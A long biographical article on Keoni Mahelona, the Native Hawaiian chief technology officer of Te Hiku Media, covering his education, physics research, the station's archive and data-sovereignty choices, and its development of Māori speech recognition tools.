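# Keoni Mahelona: the career of Te Hiku Media's chief technology officer

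## Childhood on Kauaʻi, education and early engineering work

Keoni Mahelona is an engineer from the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi and the chief technology officer of Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in Kaitaia, New Zealand, that also builds language technology. He is Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian) and has lived in Aotearoa, the Māori name for New Zealand, since 2009. Te Hiku Media belongs collectively to five iwi (Māori tribes) of the far north, according to the MacDiarmid Institute's *Keoni Mahelona and Te Reo Māori* (2018). Much of its work supports the revival of te reo Māori, the Māori language, which has been an official language of New Zealand since 1987. Mahelona became known there for his work on automatic speech recognition, software that turns recorded speech into text. He also publicly advocates Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control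 data about their members or produced by them.

Mahelona came to his work at Te Hiku Media through mechanical engineering, physics, a dairy farm and a failed water company. Most of what has been published about those years comes from Mahelona himself, in interviews and in a story he told on stage in 2017.

### Anahola

Mahelona grew up in Anahola, on Kauaʻi, in a house that his father built by hand. *Faces of the Diaspora*, a profile in the Office of Hawaiian Affairs newspaper *Ka Wai Ola*, gives the fullest account of his life there. The extended family gathered on an agricultural homestead lot that an uncle had received in 1985, and Mahelona's father grew flowers and bananas ("the best bananas on the island", according to his son). The father belonged to the generation of the Hawaiian Renaissance, the cultural revival that began in the 1970s. He was sure of his Hawaiian identity but longed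 to learn ʻōlelo Hawaiʻi, the Hawaiian language, which Mahelona's grandfather had not passed on. Mahelona inherited that longing, and years later it led him to work on the Hawaiian language from New Zealand.

Mahelona's (2017) stage story in *Swimming With Sharks* is about money and television. His family added to their house whenever they could afford to. It had no separate rooms or mains electricity, so a petrol generator powered the television. The house stood in a hollow, and an aerial on the hill above picked up a few stations from the next island, including one that showed *Star Trek*. Every Monday at seven, he watched *Voyager* and listened for the generator's sound to change, which meant it was running out of petrol. When it did, he ran outside and shouted for his father, who usually had a spare can ready and otherwise siphoned petrol from the car.

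Mahelona wanted to be an actor, then an astronaut, while his grandmother expected him to become a brain surgeon. At about ten he designed a wind turbine for the roof of a car, to recover energy from the air the car pushed through. He told the audience at a stage performance that he did not yet know the laws of thermodynamics. The family car was so decrepit that he asked for a lift to school early, before his friends could see it. He and his sister resolved to get an education so that neither they nor their parents would have to live in what they called a shack. Ka Wai Ola reports the same resolve, and adds his recollection that his school friends, who often were not Hawaiian, had nice houses, while the Hawaiians were often the poor people. The stage performance is comic, and Mahelona admits in it that he may say things worked out "in a roundabout way" to justify his choices, but its outline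 matches what he told the newspaper.

### Olin, Waikato and Babson

In 2003 Mahelona graduated with honours from Kamehameha Schools Kapālama, the Honolulu campus of a private school system that gives preference to Native Hawaiian applicants. He had worked out that engineers could go into space, "especially ones from MIT". Both MIT and the Franklin W. Olin College of Engineering, a new college near Boston, accepted him. He says he flipped a coin to choose between them, but that he had already weighed the matter and the coin only confirmed his decision.

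He chose mechanical engineering at Olin partly because he liked the professors and partly because it seemed the safer of the broad degrees. During the coursework he gave up his dream of inventing a warp drive. He graduated in 2007, in the college's second graduating class. He told Ka Wai Ola that the snow in Massachusetts was easier to get used to than American culture.

During the degree he spent a trimester at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, where he studied theatre and the Māori language, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Keoni Mahelona*. He found the country far more like Hawaiʻi than Boston was. Te Pūnaha Matatini's *Keoni Mahelona*, a profile by a New Zealand research centre, describes him as first arriving as a Fulbright scholar, which would have been in 2009. But Ka Wai Ola and Victoria University both place an exchange before the scholarship, and Mahelona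 said on stage that he first came "on a study abroad". The exchange almost certainly came first, and the research centre's short profile probably merges the two arrivals.

Sources also disagree on a smaller point, the name of his business degree from nearby Babson College. Olin College's *Olin Alum Using AI to Preserve Te Reo Māori* calls it an MBA with a concentration in technology entrepreneurship, and Victoria University of Wellington calls it a Master of Business Management. Mahelona (2013), on a crowdfunding page, listed it as an MSc in Management. Much later, in an interview for Mozilla's *Keoni Mahelona on promoting Indigenous communities, the evolution of the Fediverse*, he said he had two master's degrees in science, one of them "a business science degree, whatever that means". His own two descriptions agree, and an alumni office might use "MBA" as shorthand, so the degree was more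 likely a master of science.

### The DARPA Urban Challenge

As a student Mahelona also worked on a driverless car. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held its third competition for robot vehicles, the Urban Challenge, in November 2007. It was the first in which the cars had to obey traffic law. *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, by Leonard, How and colleagues, describes the rules. Each car had to drive itself 60 miles in six hours, among other traffic, on the streets of a former air force base. It had to keep to its lane, take its proper turn at intersections, overtake and merge. DARPA gave the teams a digital map of the roads 24 hours before the start, and on the day a list of checkpoints for each of three missions. It imposed time penalties for dangerous or mistaken driving. *MIT Team Designs Autonomous Vehicle*,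 a September 2007 report in the student newspaper The Tech, mentions large potholes among the planned obstacles.

Thirty-five teams took part in the qualifying event, eleven went on to the race, and six finished. Team MIT, a partnership of MIT, Olin College and the engineering laboratory Draper, came fourth with a Land Rover named Talos.

Olin worked mostly on the car itself. The team's development plan, *DARPA Urban Challenge* (Leonard, How and colleagues, 2006), put the Olin professor David Barrett in charge of the vehicle's mechanical, electrical and safety systems. It also set aside DARPA money for a group of Olin undergraduates and proposed an early test track in a car park on or near the Olin campus. The onboard computers needed more power than any alternator for that class of car could supply, so the team installed a generator. For safety, the car had five operating modes, and before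 it could drive itself it had to stay braked for five seconds with its roof lights and alarm on while the control unit checked the computers.

Mahelona's biography on a 2019 podcast page, Greater Than Code's *Keoni Mahelona*, says he worked on driverless cars with MIT "back in the DARPA urban challenge days". *Team MIT Urban Challenge Technical Report* (Leonard, Barrett and colleagues, 2007) lists him among its 22 authors and puts the number of Olin undergraduates on the team at six. The later paper on Talos lists him under Olin as "Keoni Maheloni", beside Barrett and two others. These papers confirm that he was on the team but not what he did, since the author lists don't include tasks. Given Barrett's role, it is a fair guess that he worked on the vehicle's hardware or safety systems, but many team members had substantial roles on more than one subteam.

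After Olin he worked in Boston for a year at a robotics company he does not name in the stage story. He kept thinking about New Zealand, and describes catching smells in the street or the garden that reminded him of it, though nothing in Boston could have produced them.

### Physics in Wellington

In 2009 Mahelona returned to New Zealand on a Fulbright scholarship, an American government award for study abroad, to join the computational nanotechnology group at Victoria University of Wellington. That year he also met Peter-Lucas Jones, now Te Hiku Media's chief executive and his life partner. He has given two different reasons for going. According to the university's profile, he wanted to live where people valued his Native Hawaiian knowledge, as he had seen people in New Zealand value Māori knowledge, and to connect it with Western science. He hoped eventually to help develop a high-technology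 sector in Hawaiʻi and reduce the islands' dependence on imported food. On stage in 2017, he said he had studied nanotechnology to become a "filthy rich entrepreneur". Both reasons may well be true, since he added that he had wanted the money to buy back land in Hawaiʻi for his people.

The master's thesis, Mahelona (2011), in *Molecular Dynamics*, had the physicist Shaun Hendy as its supervisor. Molecular dynamics is a way of simulating matter atom by atom. The computer works out the force on every atom from its neighbours, moves each atom a tiny step and repeats the calculation many thousands of times. For liquids Mahelona used a standard simple model, the Lennard-Jones potential, in which the energy of two atoms at distance *r* is

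V(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶].

Here σ sets the size of the atoms and ε sets the strength of their attraction. The first term describes the repulsion between atoms that are too close together, and the second describes their attraction at larger distances.

He first applied this to slip, the movement of a liquid along a solid surface it touches. Slip occurs on some surfaces, although textbook fluid mechanics assumes it doesn't, and physicists measure it as a "slip length". Mahelona simulated surfaces made of patches with different slip lengths to find their overall slip. The patch with the least slip dominated, in good agreement with an existing theory.

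Mahelona next studied water drops on superhydrophobic surfaces, which repel water so strongly that it beads up. The lotus leaf is the usual example. Small bumps cover the leaf, so water never completely touches it. Mahelona varied the drop's size, the slip length and gravity, and proposed a formula for the drop's speed. The formula matched his simulations better in some conditions than in others.

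The rest of the thesis is about graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Mahelona calculated the energy it takes to peel graphene off graphite and off nickel nanoparticles, and his figures agreed well with published results. He also tried to reproduce the tiny bubbles that form in graphene grown on platinum. Metal typically shrinks as it cools while graphene expands, so the sheet buckles. He produced a basic bubble by squeezing the edges of a simulated flake, but getting a tall, smooth one depended on how he pinned the atoms at the boundary. He concluded that a convincing simulation would need more accurate models.

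*The rolling and slipping of droplets on superhydrophobic surfaces* (Smith, Mahelona and Hendy, 2017) continued the work on drops, starting from an older theory in which a drop purely rolls and its speed is inversely proportional to its radius, so small drops move faster than large ones. In simulations of a surface tilted by ten degrees, speed instead rose with radius until the drops were large enough for gravity to flatten them. The best explanation was friction at the contact line, the rim where the drop meets the surface and catches on its ridges or posts. If that friction is the main drag and the drop slips a great deal, speed becomes proportional to radius. Real leaves allow much less slip than the simulated surfaces, and on them the researchers expect the liquid's viscosity to be the main source of drag. The lotus leaf, which prompted the work, therefore probably follows the older theory.

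### Farm work and water

Mahelona received his master's degree in physics in 2011. He now had three degrees but could not find an engineering job. Years later, he told Ka Wai Ola that he remembers this as the first time his race played a part in shutting him out: "I won't say it was the main reason, but it was definitely there". He named no employer or incident that would let anyone check this.

He did yard work, photography and consulting instead. Then he and Jones moved north to where Jones's parents lived, and Mahelona helped on the family farm, milking cows and planting kūmara (sweet potatoes).

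At the same time, he returned to water research. On the 2013 crowdfunding page, he said he had spent a year and a half on nanotechnologies for global water problems, which puts the start of that work in about early 2012. Olin College describes the venture that followed as a short-lived startup building a device to collect water from the environment to supplement rural supplies. On stage, Mahelona said he had thought of water as "the next gold" and that the startup "died in three months", which he called "painful".

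WaterGenie, the only water company with a public record, does not fit Olin College's description because its product monitored water rather than collecting it. The company came out of a startup weekend for social enterprises in Wellington in August 2013, according to Scoop's *WaterGenie Grants Water Consumption Wishes to Australia & NZ*. Its solar-powered meter sat on a household's water tank and sent readings to a website, which predicted how long the water would last, using climate forecasts to estimate how much more the tank would gain. Mahelona appealed for money on the crowdfunding page, citing the island of Waiheke as an early market and contacts in the far north as another. In October he thanked his backers for a successful campaign.

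Either the startup that failed was a separate attempt to sell the water collector, or it was WaterGenie, and Olin College's profile merged the company with the earlier research. The second seems a little more likely. WaterGenie's known dates, August to October 2013, are consistent with a company that lasted about three months, and Mahelona told his backers that it would help develop the unfinished nanotechnologies, so he saw the two projects as one. Some of his interest in water outlasted the company. The droplet paper lists his affiliation as the Wai Foundation in Taipā, a settlement in the far north, and *wai* is the Māori word for water.

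## Joining Te Hiku Media and working with Peter-Lucas Jones

Mahelona came to broadcasting through Jones, who took charge of Te Hiku Media in 2012, when the station was in financial trouble. Mahelona helped him understand the accounts, then rebuilt the station's website, and joined the staff in 2014.

### The station and its owners

Te Hiku Media, in full Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, dates from 10 December 1990. In the podcast episode *Rebooting AI for Māori Language Learning*, Mahelona told the host, Angela Glover Blackwell, that it began broadcasting from a portable toilet converted into a transmission site, with an aerial on top of a hill. Piripi Walker writes in the official encyclopedia *Te Ara* that the government's broadcasting agency started funding iwi radio in 1990, and that the country had 21 iwi stations by 2020.

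The station's staff interviewed elders on air and took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to important community meetings. The archive includes speakers born in the late 19th century. One of them is Jones's grandmother, Raiha Moeroa, whose Māori was largely untouched by colonial influence, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Mahelona's conference slides, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), put the archive at about 1,600 recordings, on video and cassette tapes. The station had also put 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio on its website since November 2014.

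Te Hiku Media belongs to the five iwi of the far north, Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu, and all five have representatives on its board. The Pulitzer Center's article calls it a station "run by life partners Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona", which is a fair description of who manages much of its work but could suggest that they own it. The government's Charities Register lists the station as an incorporated society with a chair, a treasurer and several trustees. Its officers include Jones, as chief executive, but not Mahelona.

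The station's elders had a direct say in its move online. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), a journal article by the station, describes a meeting on 30 May 2013 at Mahimaru Marae, a communal meeting ground of Ngāi Takoto, where elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that set the station's digital direction. Jones described the same way of working in a 2019 talk, *Digital Sovereignty*. He said that he and his colleagues should take new ideas back to their people and see whether they were ready, instead of deciding for them.

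Jones is from Kaitaia and belongs to Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto and Ngāti Kahu. The World Economic Forum's *Peter Lucas Kaaka Jones* describes him as a highly proficient speaker of Māori who chairs the national network of iwi radio stations and the tribal council of Te Aupōuri, is deputy chair of Māori Television, and has been an elected member of the Northland Regional Council. In an interview with Radio New Zealand, which the NZ Herald carried, he said he took over at Te Hiku Media with a mandate to lead the station through a "digital transformation", and that three elders helped him a great deal. One was Hekenukumai Pūhipi, a master navigator and canoe builder.

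### From the accounts to the website

Jones and Mahelona met at a barbecue for members of their Wellington swimming club. The Charities Register lists Jones as chief executive from 26 March 2012. Other sources call him general manager, a title he still used in 2019. Probably only his title changed, and the register lists his current title with his original start date.

While Mahelona worked on the farm of Jones's father, Jones was trying to repair what Ka Wai Ola calls his new employer's "dismal financial situation". Mahelona helped him analyse the figures, and Jones turned the finances around. This account, from a profile of Mahelona, includes no numbers, so it is hard to tell how much his analysis contributed. The register's later figures fit a recovery. In the year to June 2016 the station took in NZ$837,384 and spent about $63,000 less. Its income passed $1 million in 2018 and $4 million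 in 2022, as it won government money for language technology. In the year to June 2025 it took in about $3.7 million and spent about $204,000 more than that, its first deficit in ten years.

In 2013, New Zealand's switch from analogue to digital broadcasting ended the signal of Te Hiku TV, a small local channel the station had run since 2010. The station replaced it with a 24-hour online channel. Mahelona describes this in a blog post for the research centre Te Pūnaha Matatini, apparently from 2016. Only 20 to 40 per cent of households in the towns Te Hiku TV had served were on the internet, and he assumed the share was lower among its mostly Māori and elderly audience. He concedes that "no one watched" the 24-hour channel. But people did watch single programmes on demand, and the station found that the equipment it had bought could also stream live events.

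It first did so in November 2014, when the Hawaiian voyaging canoe Hōkūleʻa reached Aotearoa and Pūhipi asked the station to cover the arrival. About 350 people watched online. For Waitangi Day, the national day, in February 2015, presenters reported from around the treaty grounds using iPhones and Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. Mahelona recalls dropouts and "tonnes of bloopers". The crew ended up beside the portable toilets after mainstream media complained that a Māori organisation was getting preferential treatment.

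Mahelona joined in 2014, while this was under way. He told Mozilla that he "sort of started" because his partner needed help with a website, which "turned into an entire digital platform". In the blog post he says "we" even about the decisions of 2013, so he may already have been helping informally, or may just have been speaking for the station.

### Why the archive did not go on YouTube

According to the station, 84 per cent of the members of its iwi live outside the far north, out of range of its transmitters. Jones wanted them to be able to hear their elders' language, and the iwi gave him permission to digitise the archive. Neither he nor Mahelona wanted to host it on YouTube, Facebook or SoundCloud, although these were free and already had enormous audiences.

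Their main objection was to the terms of use. Anyone who uploads a recording to such a site gives the company a licence to use it. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* cites a clause in Google's terms that lets the company create "derivative works", or new works made from the uploaded one. The station argues that a speech recognition model trained on the recordings could count as such a work. Google, which owns YouTube, could then sell the use of that model through its cloud computing business, and the buyers might include descendants of the people on the tapes. Mahelona made the same argument about SoundCloud and YouTube to Olin College. The station's complaint about Facebook is more about the information the company collects about its users and how it predicts their behaviour.

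The Pulitzer Center's article goes further, saying that an upload would have let the technology giants do "what they wanted" with the data. That is too strong, since a licence to make derivative works is broad but still has terms, and the station says only that it "may include" the training of models. It is unclear how far this reasoning shaped the decision at the time, because the terms the station cites date from the early 2020s. In the earlier blog post, Mahelona doesn't mention licences or machine learning but appeals to the reader's sense of what is fitting: "Can you imagine uploading those tāonga to SoundCloud or Youtube? Neither can we." (*Taonga* are treasures.) The station was reluctant to upload early on, but its detailed case about training may have come later, once it was training its own models and knew what recordings were worth.

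The second problem was copyright, which affected live broadcasts more than the archive. Te Hiku Media pays an annual fee to play copyrighted music in its livestreams. YouTube and Facebook use software to check whether a stream has the rights to its music, and the software can cut off the stream if it finds a protected song. According to Mahelona, it would automatically cut off Te Hiku Media's streams despite the licence. The station could therefore lose its broadcast of a festival or performance partway through.

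Mahelona built the alternative, which the station launched in November 2014 as the Whare Kōrero, or "house of information". Its public website offered live streams and on-demand recordings. The same system handled streaming, ordinary broadcasting, content management and archive storage, so that staff could spend less time on technical chores. It could also record which people and iwi appeared in an item, details that the operator of a general video site has no particular reason to keep. Mahelona also wrote software for the station's livestreams, according to Olin College, and in the blog post he offered to build a web-based tool for switching between several iPhones if another iwi station needed help with streaming. In 2015 the station won a government grant to develop the platform further.

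The team could also see how people used the archive. Now and then an old interview suddenly drew many viewers, and the staff worked out that the elder in it had just died and that a relative had known where to find the recording.

None of this made the station independent of American technology companies. According to the same blog post, it used Google Analytics to count its visitors, though Mahelona was considering an open-source replacement. It also kept its Facebook page, and he told Mozilla that so many of "our people" are on such platforms that "we have to use them in some cases". His 2022 slides describe language software built with Django, a free toolkit for making websites, and hosted on Amazon's cloud. In them he advises paying for storage or keeping the data locally, and staying off free services. He accepts renting space from a company but not giving it rights over the contents.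 This is a more modest aim than doing without big companies altogether, and one that a small station could afford.

### The chief technology officer

At first Mahelona was the only technical staff member. The team he leads later grew to about ten people, including data scientists and software developers. His official biography says he decides "every day" which digital tools to use, where to store data and how to share it.

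In the 2022 slides, Mahelona recommends using labelling software that an organisation can run on its own machines, and adding extra login checks for outside collaborators, whose passwords he considers a weak point. He advises against storing data at universities. If that is unavoidable, he says, the Indigenous partners should hold "the keys" to the database and oversee access. He told Mozilla that security still makes him anxious, because automated programs keep trying to log in to the station's online forms and he cannot rule out that someone is after the language data. He doesn't decide alone who may use that data. Jones told the Pulitzer Center that data scientists from outside the community have to ask before they try something out, and that the station has let some go because they "just want access to our data".

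Mahelona's job also includes research. The business ministry's page *Leveraging te reo Māori natural language processing for collaborative climate change action* names him as science leader of a two-year contract, worth $999,999, that began in October 2023. The project aimed to help communities combine ancestral knowledge with scientific research as they prepare for climate change. His physics degree has also helped him defend Te Hiku Media's science funding. He told Mozilla that a media organisation, which he does not name but calls "quite racist", once filed an official information request asking why a Māori broadcaster was receiving that funding. He answered that Te Hiku Media had a scientist on its staff and the other organisation did not.

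It is unclear when he became chief technology officer. The Pulitzer Center's article says he joined with that title, but in October 2018 the MacDiarmid Institute was still calling him "Tech guy". That may have been a joke, and he had little need for the title of chief while he was the only technical staff member. He had the title by September 2021, when Hiraishi's *Teaching Computers ʻŌlelo Hawaiʻi Prompts Debate on Data Sovereignty* (2021) used it on Hawaiʻi Public Radio. The most recent dated record of him in the post is the programme entry for Mahelona's *Te Hiku* (2025), a talk on 3 December 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

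### Sharing the work and the credit

Jones deals with the iwi, the elders and the funders, and many of the projects start with him. In 2016, for instance, he set out to interview native speakers in their nineties and publish the interviews with transcripts, and Mahelona had to find technology that could transcribe them. Suzanne Duncan, the chief operating officer, gets much less press attention, but the Pulitzer Center credits her equally with the two men for planning to build a speech corpus from volunteers' recordings and for contacting the community groups that supplied them.

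Mahelona and Jones have been honoured individually. In October 2023 Mahelona attended the ceremony for Mozilla's Rise25 awards, which honour 25 people a year for their work on the internet. Mozilla recognised him as a "builder". In September 2024 TIME magazine put Jones on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The entry, *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2024), credits "the team at Te Hiku Media" with building its speech recognition model and doesn't mention Mahelona or Duncan. Jones told Radio New Zealand that "it's not one person that achieves this", and thanked every member of staff.

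Each award suits its recipient, since TIME chose the leader responsible for Te Hiku Media and Mozilla chose someone who builds the organisation's tools. But a reader who knew of only one award would get a skewed idea of how the two divide the work.

### A Hawaiian at a Māori station

Te Hiku Media's position is that Māori-led organisations should create the tools for the Māori language, but Mahelona, who is in charge of building its tools, is Hawaiian, not Māori. He raised this himself at the start of his interview with Blackwell, saying that Māori should really be the ones to speak about the injustices in their history. He added that he was speaking for a Māori organisation with the support of its board, which represents the five iwi. Blackwell had asked for some history, so Mahelona gave a short version. He dated the Māori Language Act to 1984, three years too early, a small mistake that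 lends some support to his view that Māori should tell this history.

He gave Olin College a similar answer, saying that he isn't Māori, but Jones and many of their colleagues are, and the iwi sit on the board. This fits the advice in his slides, where he calls for an Indigenous project leader or, failing that, shared leadership that is more than half Indigenous, but doesn't require every engineer to belong to the community. The board's approval means he may speak for the station. But a board is unlikely to examine many of his everyday technical choices closely, so those depend more on his judgement and on the Māori colleagues around him.

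Mahelona sees his background as part of what he brings to the job. He told Mozilla that what mattered most to him was how closely his values as a Native Hawaiian matched those of the Māori community, since both peoples have struggled for generations to regain control of their land. But he lives overseas and doesn't work in the community in Hawaiʻi, and he told Ka Wai Ola that he still has to build relationships there.

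## Building speech recognition for Māori and Hawaiian

Te Hiku Media took up speech recognition because it had interviews that hardly anyone could transcribe. Jones wanted transcripts of his 2016 interviews in which learners could hover over a word or expression to see its meaning. Mahelona told Blackwell that only a handful of people understood the speakers well enough to transcribe them. The elders used dialect and idioms not heard elsewhere in the country, so a transcriber had to come from the same tribe or language group. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri gave Mahelona the idea of having a computer transcribe the interviews.

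A speech model learns from a corpus of recordings paired with transcripts. Te Hiku Media had the recordings but not the transcripts, and the model was meant to reduce the work of the few people who could write them. Many learners, though, could read Māori aloud much better than they could make out the words in a recording. Mahelona, Jones and Duncan therefore decided to give people prepared sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and ask them to record themselves reading, so that every recording would come with a transcript.

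### The 2018 campaign

Elders were the first to read aloud for the project, at the station. In *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on the chipmaker NVIDIA's blog, Lee quotes Mahelona as saying that the elders' support and voices mattered a great deal, but that the project needed far more speech, including from children and second-language learners. In 2018 Te Hiku Media invited everyone to read in a campaign called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"). New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund paid for the project, according to Harley's *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025).

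The three organisers contacted every Māori community group they could find, including performing arts troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. The average recording lasted about 5.6 seconds, and the average person contributed a little over seven minutes. Te Mihinga Komene, an educator, recorded 4,000 phrases, which would be more than six hours of speech if hers were of average length.

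Komene told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku Media had promised to act as a guardian of the recordings while contributors kept ownership of their audio. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) chose the campaign as one of three case studies of participatory AI, in which the people a system affects help to make it. They rated it highly because the community also kept control of what anyone built with its speech. In another case, a volunteer project on machine translation for African languages, companies could profit from the shared data. Still, most of the 2,500 contributors took part by reading for a few minutes, and Te Hiku Media and its board made the later decisions.

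### The first model

The team built its first model with DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recognition software. DeepSpeech used a recurrent neural network, which processes a recording in short slices and uses information from earlier slices to interpret each new sound. The Pulitzer Center describes the result as an existing Mozilla model that Te Hiku Media adapted with its own data. But *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a paper Mahelona co-wrote with Duncan, Leoni and others, mentions only DeepSpeech's architecture, so the team may have trained the network from scratch. The paper also gives the amount of training data as nearly 400 hours, perhaps because people kept recording after the competition.

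Māori spelling probably made the task easier because it is much more regular than English spelling. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (James, Shields and colleagues, 2022) explains that each Māori sound usually has one spelling, either a single letter or a pair such as *wh* or *ng*.

According to the Pulitzer Center, the first model was 86% accurate. Mahelona remembers a word error rate of around 15%, three months after the campaign. These are practically the same result, since "accuracy" here almost certainly means 100% minus the word error rate. *Killkan* (2024), a paper about a speech dataset for Kichwa, an Indigenous language of Ecuador, gives the standard formula:

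word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words in the correct text. Suppose someone says "my grandmother was born in the north before the war", and the software writes "my grandmother was worn in north before the big war". The transcript has one wrong word ("worn"), one missing word ("the") and one added word ("big"), so there are three errors in ten words, a rate of 30%. At 15%, a reader would have to make about one correction for every seven words.

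### The bilingual model and its tests

Māori speakers often switch into English and back, so the team then trained a new model on both languages. It used the Conformer, a newer type of network, from NVIDIA's free NeMo toolkit. The training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, partly because staff transcribed archive recordings by hand, with a senior language expert reviewing each transcript. The team trained its models in Kaitaia, on eight NVIDIA processors in a building that Mahelona calls "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling". Te Hiku Media had bought its AI computer at half price.

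Lee reported that the new models were 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English. Jones repeated the 92% figure in September 2024 in *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools*, a press release from the public broadcaster Radio New Zealand. Neither Lee nor Jones named the test used to measure accuracy.

Te Hiku Media's researchers reported in two papers that year that the word error rate had fallen from 27% to 10% since the first version, measured on Te Taumata, a benchmark they had made themselves. It has 4,835 sentences from 37 speakers. Four are native speakers born before 1930, whose Māori the team most wants its software to understand. Much of the material is interviews, in which people interrupt each other or answer with a single word. The 92% figure may come from one part of this benchmark or from a slightly different version of the model.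 These seem to be the latest accuracy figures Te Hiku Media has published.

The starting figure of 27% is much worse than the 15% that Mahelona remembers for the first model, most likely because the tests were different. The team may have first tested the model on prepared sentences like those in the campaign, which are easier to transcribe than elders chatting in an interview. If so, the early model was less useful for the archive than "86% accuracy" suggests, and it has since improved by more than the rise from 86% to 92% suggests.

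Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark favours the Māori spoken in the far north and has more male than female voices in its bilingual and English parts. They keep it private to protect the community's data, so outsiders can't repeat the test. As the model improved on the elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS, a public benchmark with only four Māori speakers. The researchers attribute this to FLEURS, which lacks native speech of this kind. They found grammatical mistakes in its sentences and poor pronunciation in two of its speakers. Their criticism is convincing, but the 10% result still doesn't show how the model would do on recordings from other regions. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a collaboration to explore AI transcription with the university's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound, which should help answer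 that question.

Speech that mixes Māori and English is harder to recognise partly because the languages share an alphabet and some spellings. *Rite*, for example, is an English noun and a Māori word meaning "to be like". Mahelona and Jones co-authored a paper with James and others on labelling 66 million words of parliamentary debates by language. Automatic rules sorted most of the words, but about a million remained ambiguous even after the researchers used neighbouring words as clues.

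English can also make a model worse at Māori. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that lost text whenever a new person began to speak. The team trained a new version on joined clips of different speakers. Its error rate fell, but the language specialists noticed that it sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which is gibberish. Native speakers in the far north commonly pronounce *wh* as *h*, so the word sounds like *hakamua*, but earlier versions had spelled such words correctly.

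The team refused to release the model because its lower error rate did not make up for mishandling the speech of the five iwi that Te Hiku Media answers to. The researchers suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the model to write every *h* sound as *h*. They added about 90 hours of recordings from Kōrero Māori, with accents from around the country, and more than 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech. The additions fixed the spelling and lowered the error rate further.

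### Papa Reo and its funding

Te Hiku Media also used this work to offer online transcription through a service called Kaituhi, and Mahelona says universities and businesses use its transcription tool. During the 2018 campaign, the team noticed that people enjoyed reading phrases and getting feedback, so it turned the speech model into a pronunciation app that identifies wrong vowels and consonants. Mahelona told Blackwell that Te Hiku Media had measured an improvement in users' pronunciation, but he gave no figures.

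The team also developed software that labels parts of speech. Mahelona told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2021) that such tools could help people find rare words and idioms in recordings. The team had less success with speech synthesis, which turns text into a spoken voice. Mahelona's slides for SIGUL (2022), a workshop on under-resourced languages, list it as an achievement, but the Pulitzer Center reported that spring that the voice had not been good enough to release. The team may have had a working voice that it chose not to release, which would fit both accounts.

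Outside developers can use most of these tools through Papa Reo, Te Hiku Media's language platform. One developer uses it to check children's pronunciation in Māori language games. In October 2019 the government awarded the project NZ$13 million over seven years, one of four awards in a $49 million fund, according to RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019). The money came from the Strategic Science Investment Fund, which supports long-term research programmes. This was the fund's first investment dedicated to data science, according to a government release on Scoop. Papa Reo was the only funded project not based at a university. The seven-year term began in 2020, so the grant should run out around the end of 2026 or soon after.

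Te Hiku Media faced doubts beyond the information request that questioned its science funding. Mahelona told Mozilla that people had said the team couldn't do it, and that even some Māori funders thought they were crazy but considered the idea worth the risk. He believes other funders turned Te Hiku Media down because it is Māori, though he doesn't name any. A funder could reasonably have hesitated over a radio station with no research record, but by the time of the Papa Reo award, Te Hiku Media had collected its corpus and built a working model. These were better evidence of its ability than its legal status as a broadcaster. The NeurIPS conference later accepted the paper on Te Hiku Media's benchmark.

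Radio New Zealand has since agreed to supply old broadcasts to train the tools to handle more dialects, the first time it has opened its archive for AI development. It also plans to use Papa Reo in its own work.

### Who did the work

Mahelona proposed using natural-language processing to solve the transcription problem, helped design the campaign, and leads the technical team. It is less clear how much of the first model he built himself. He describes that stage as pulling "some packages from the web" and training some models, and says "we" throughout.

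Mahelona had help from Dragonfly Data Science, a Wellington company that specialises in machine learning and statistics. In a 2019 press release on Scoop, Jones said that Te Hiku Media had brought the company in to support the development of speech tools during Kōrero Māori. Dragonfly's *Partnership for Papa Reo* (2019) also describes the company as supporting Te Hiku Media's project. Dragonfly probably did a substantial part of the early modelling, since Mahelona had been Te Hiku Media's only technical employee and his training was in engineering and physics.

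Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist, joined after he read about the project on social media. The Pulitzer Center credits him, Mahelona and a newly assembled team with the language-labelling and pronunciation software. Miles Thompson co-wrote the paper on the model that the team held back. That paper has seven authors and doesn't list their individual contributions. Jones mainly handled the interviews and the dealings with iwi and funders. Duncan worked on the campaign and is the first author of the benchmark paper.

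By 2024, eleven people were working on the data science project, nine of them Indigenous. Three or four data scientists and engineers studied each new model's error rates, while two or three language specialists read its transcripts. Everyone then met to decide what to do. Mahelona does not describe himself as fluent in Māori, and the *haka mua* episode shows how much his engineers needed colleagues who knew the dialect.

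### Smaller languages

Papa Reo is also meant to help communities with less data than Māori. Jason Edward Lewis, an artist and technologist who co-organises the Indigenous AI Network, doubts that many could repeat what Te Hiku Media did. Māori has an alphabet, sounds and word structure similar enough to English for existing software to work, and the Māori population is large enough to supply both recordings and data scientists. "Most other communities are not big enough for those happy accidents to occur," he told the Pulitzer Center.

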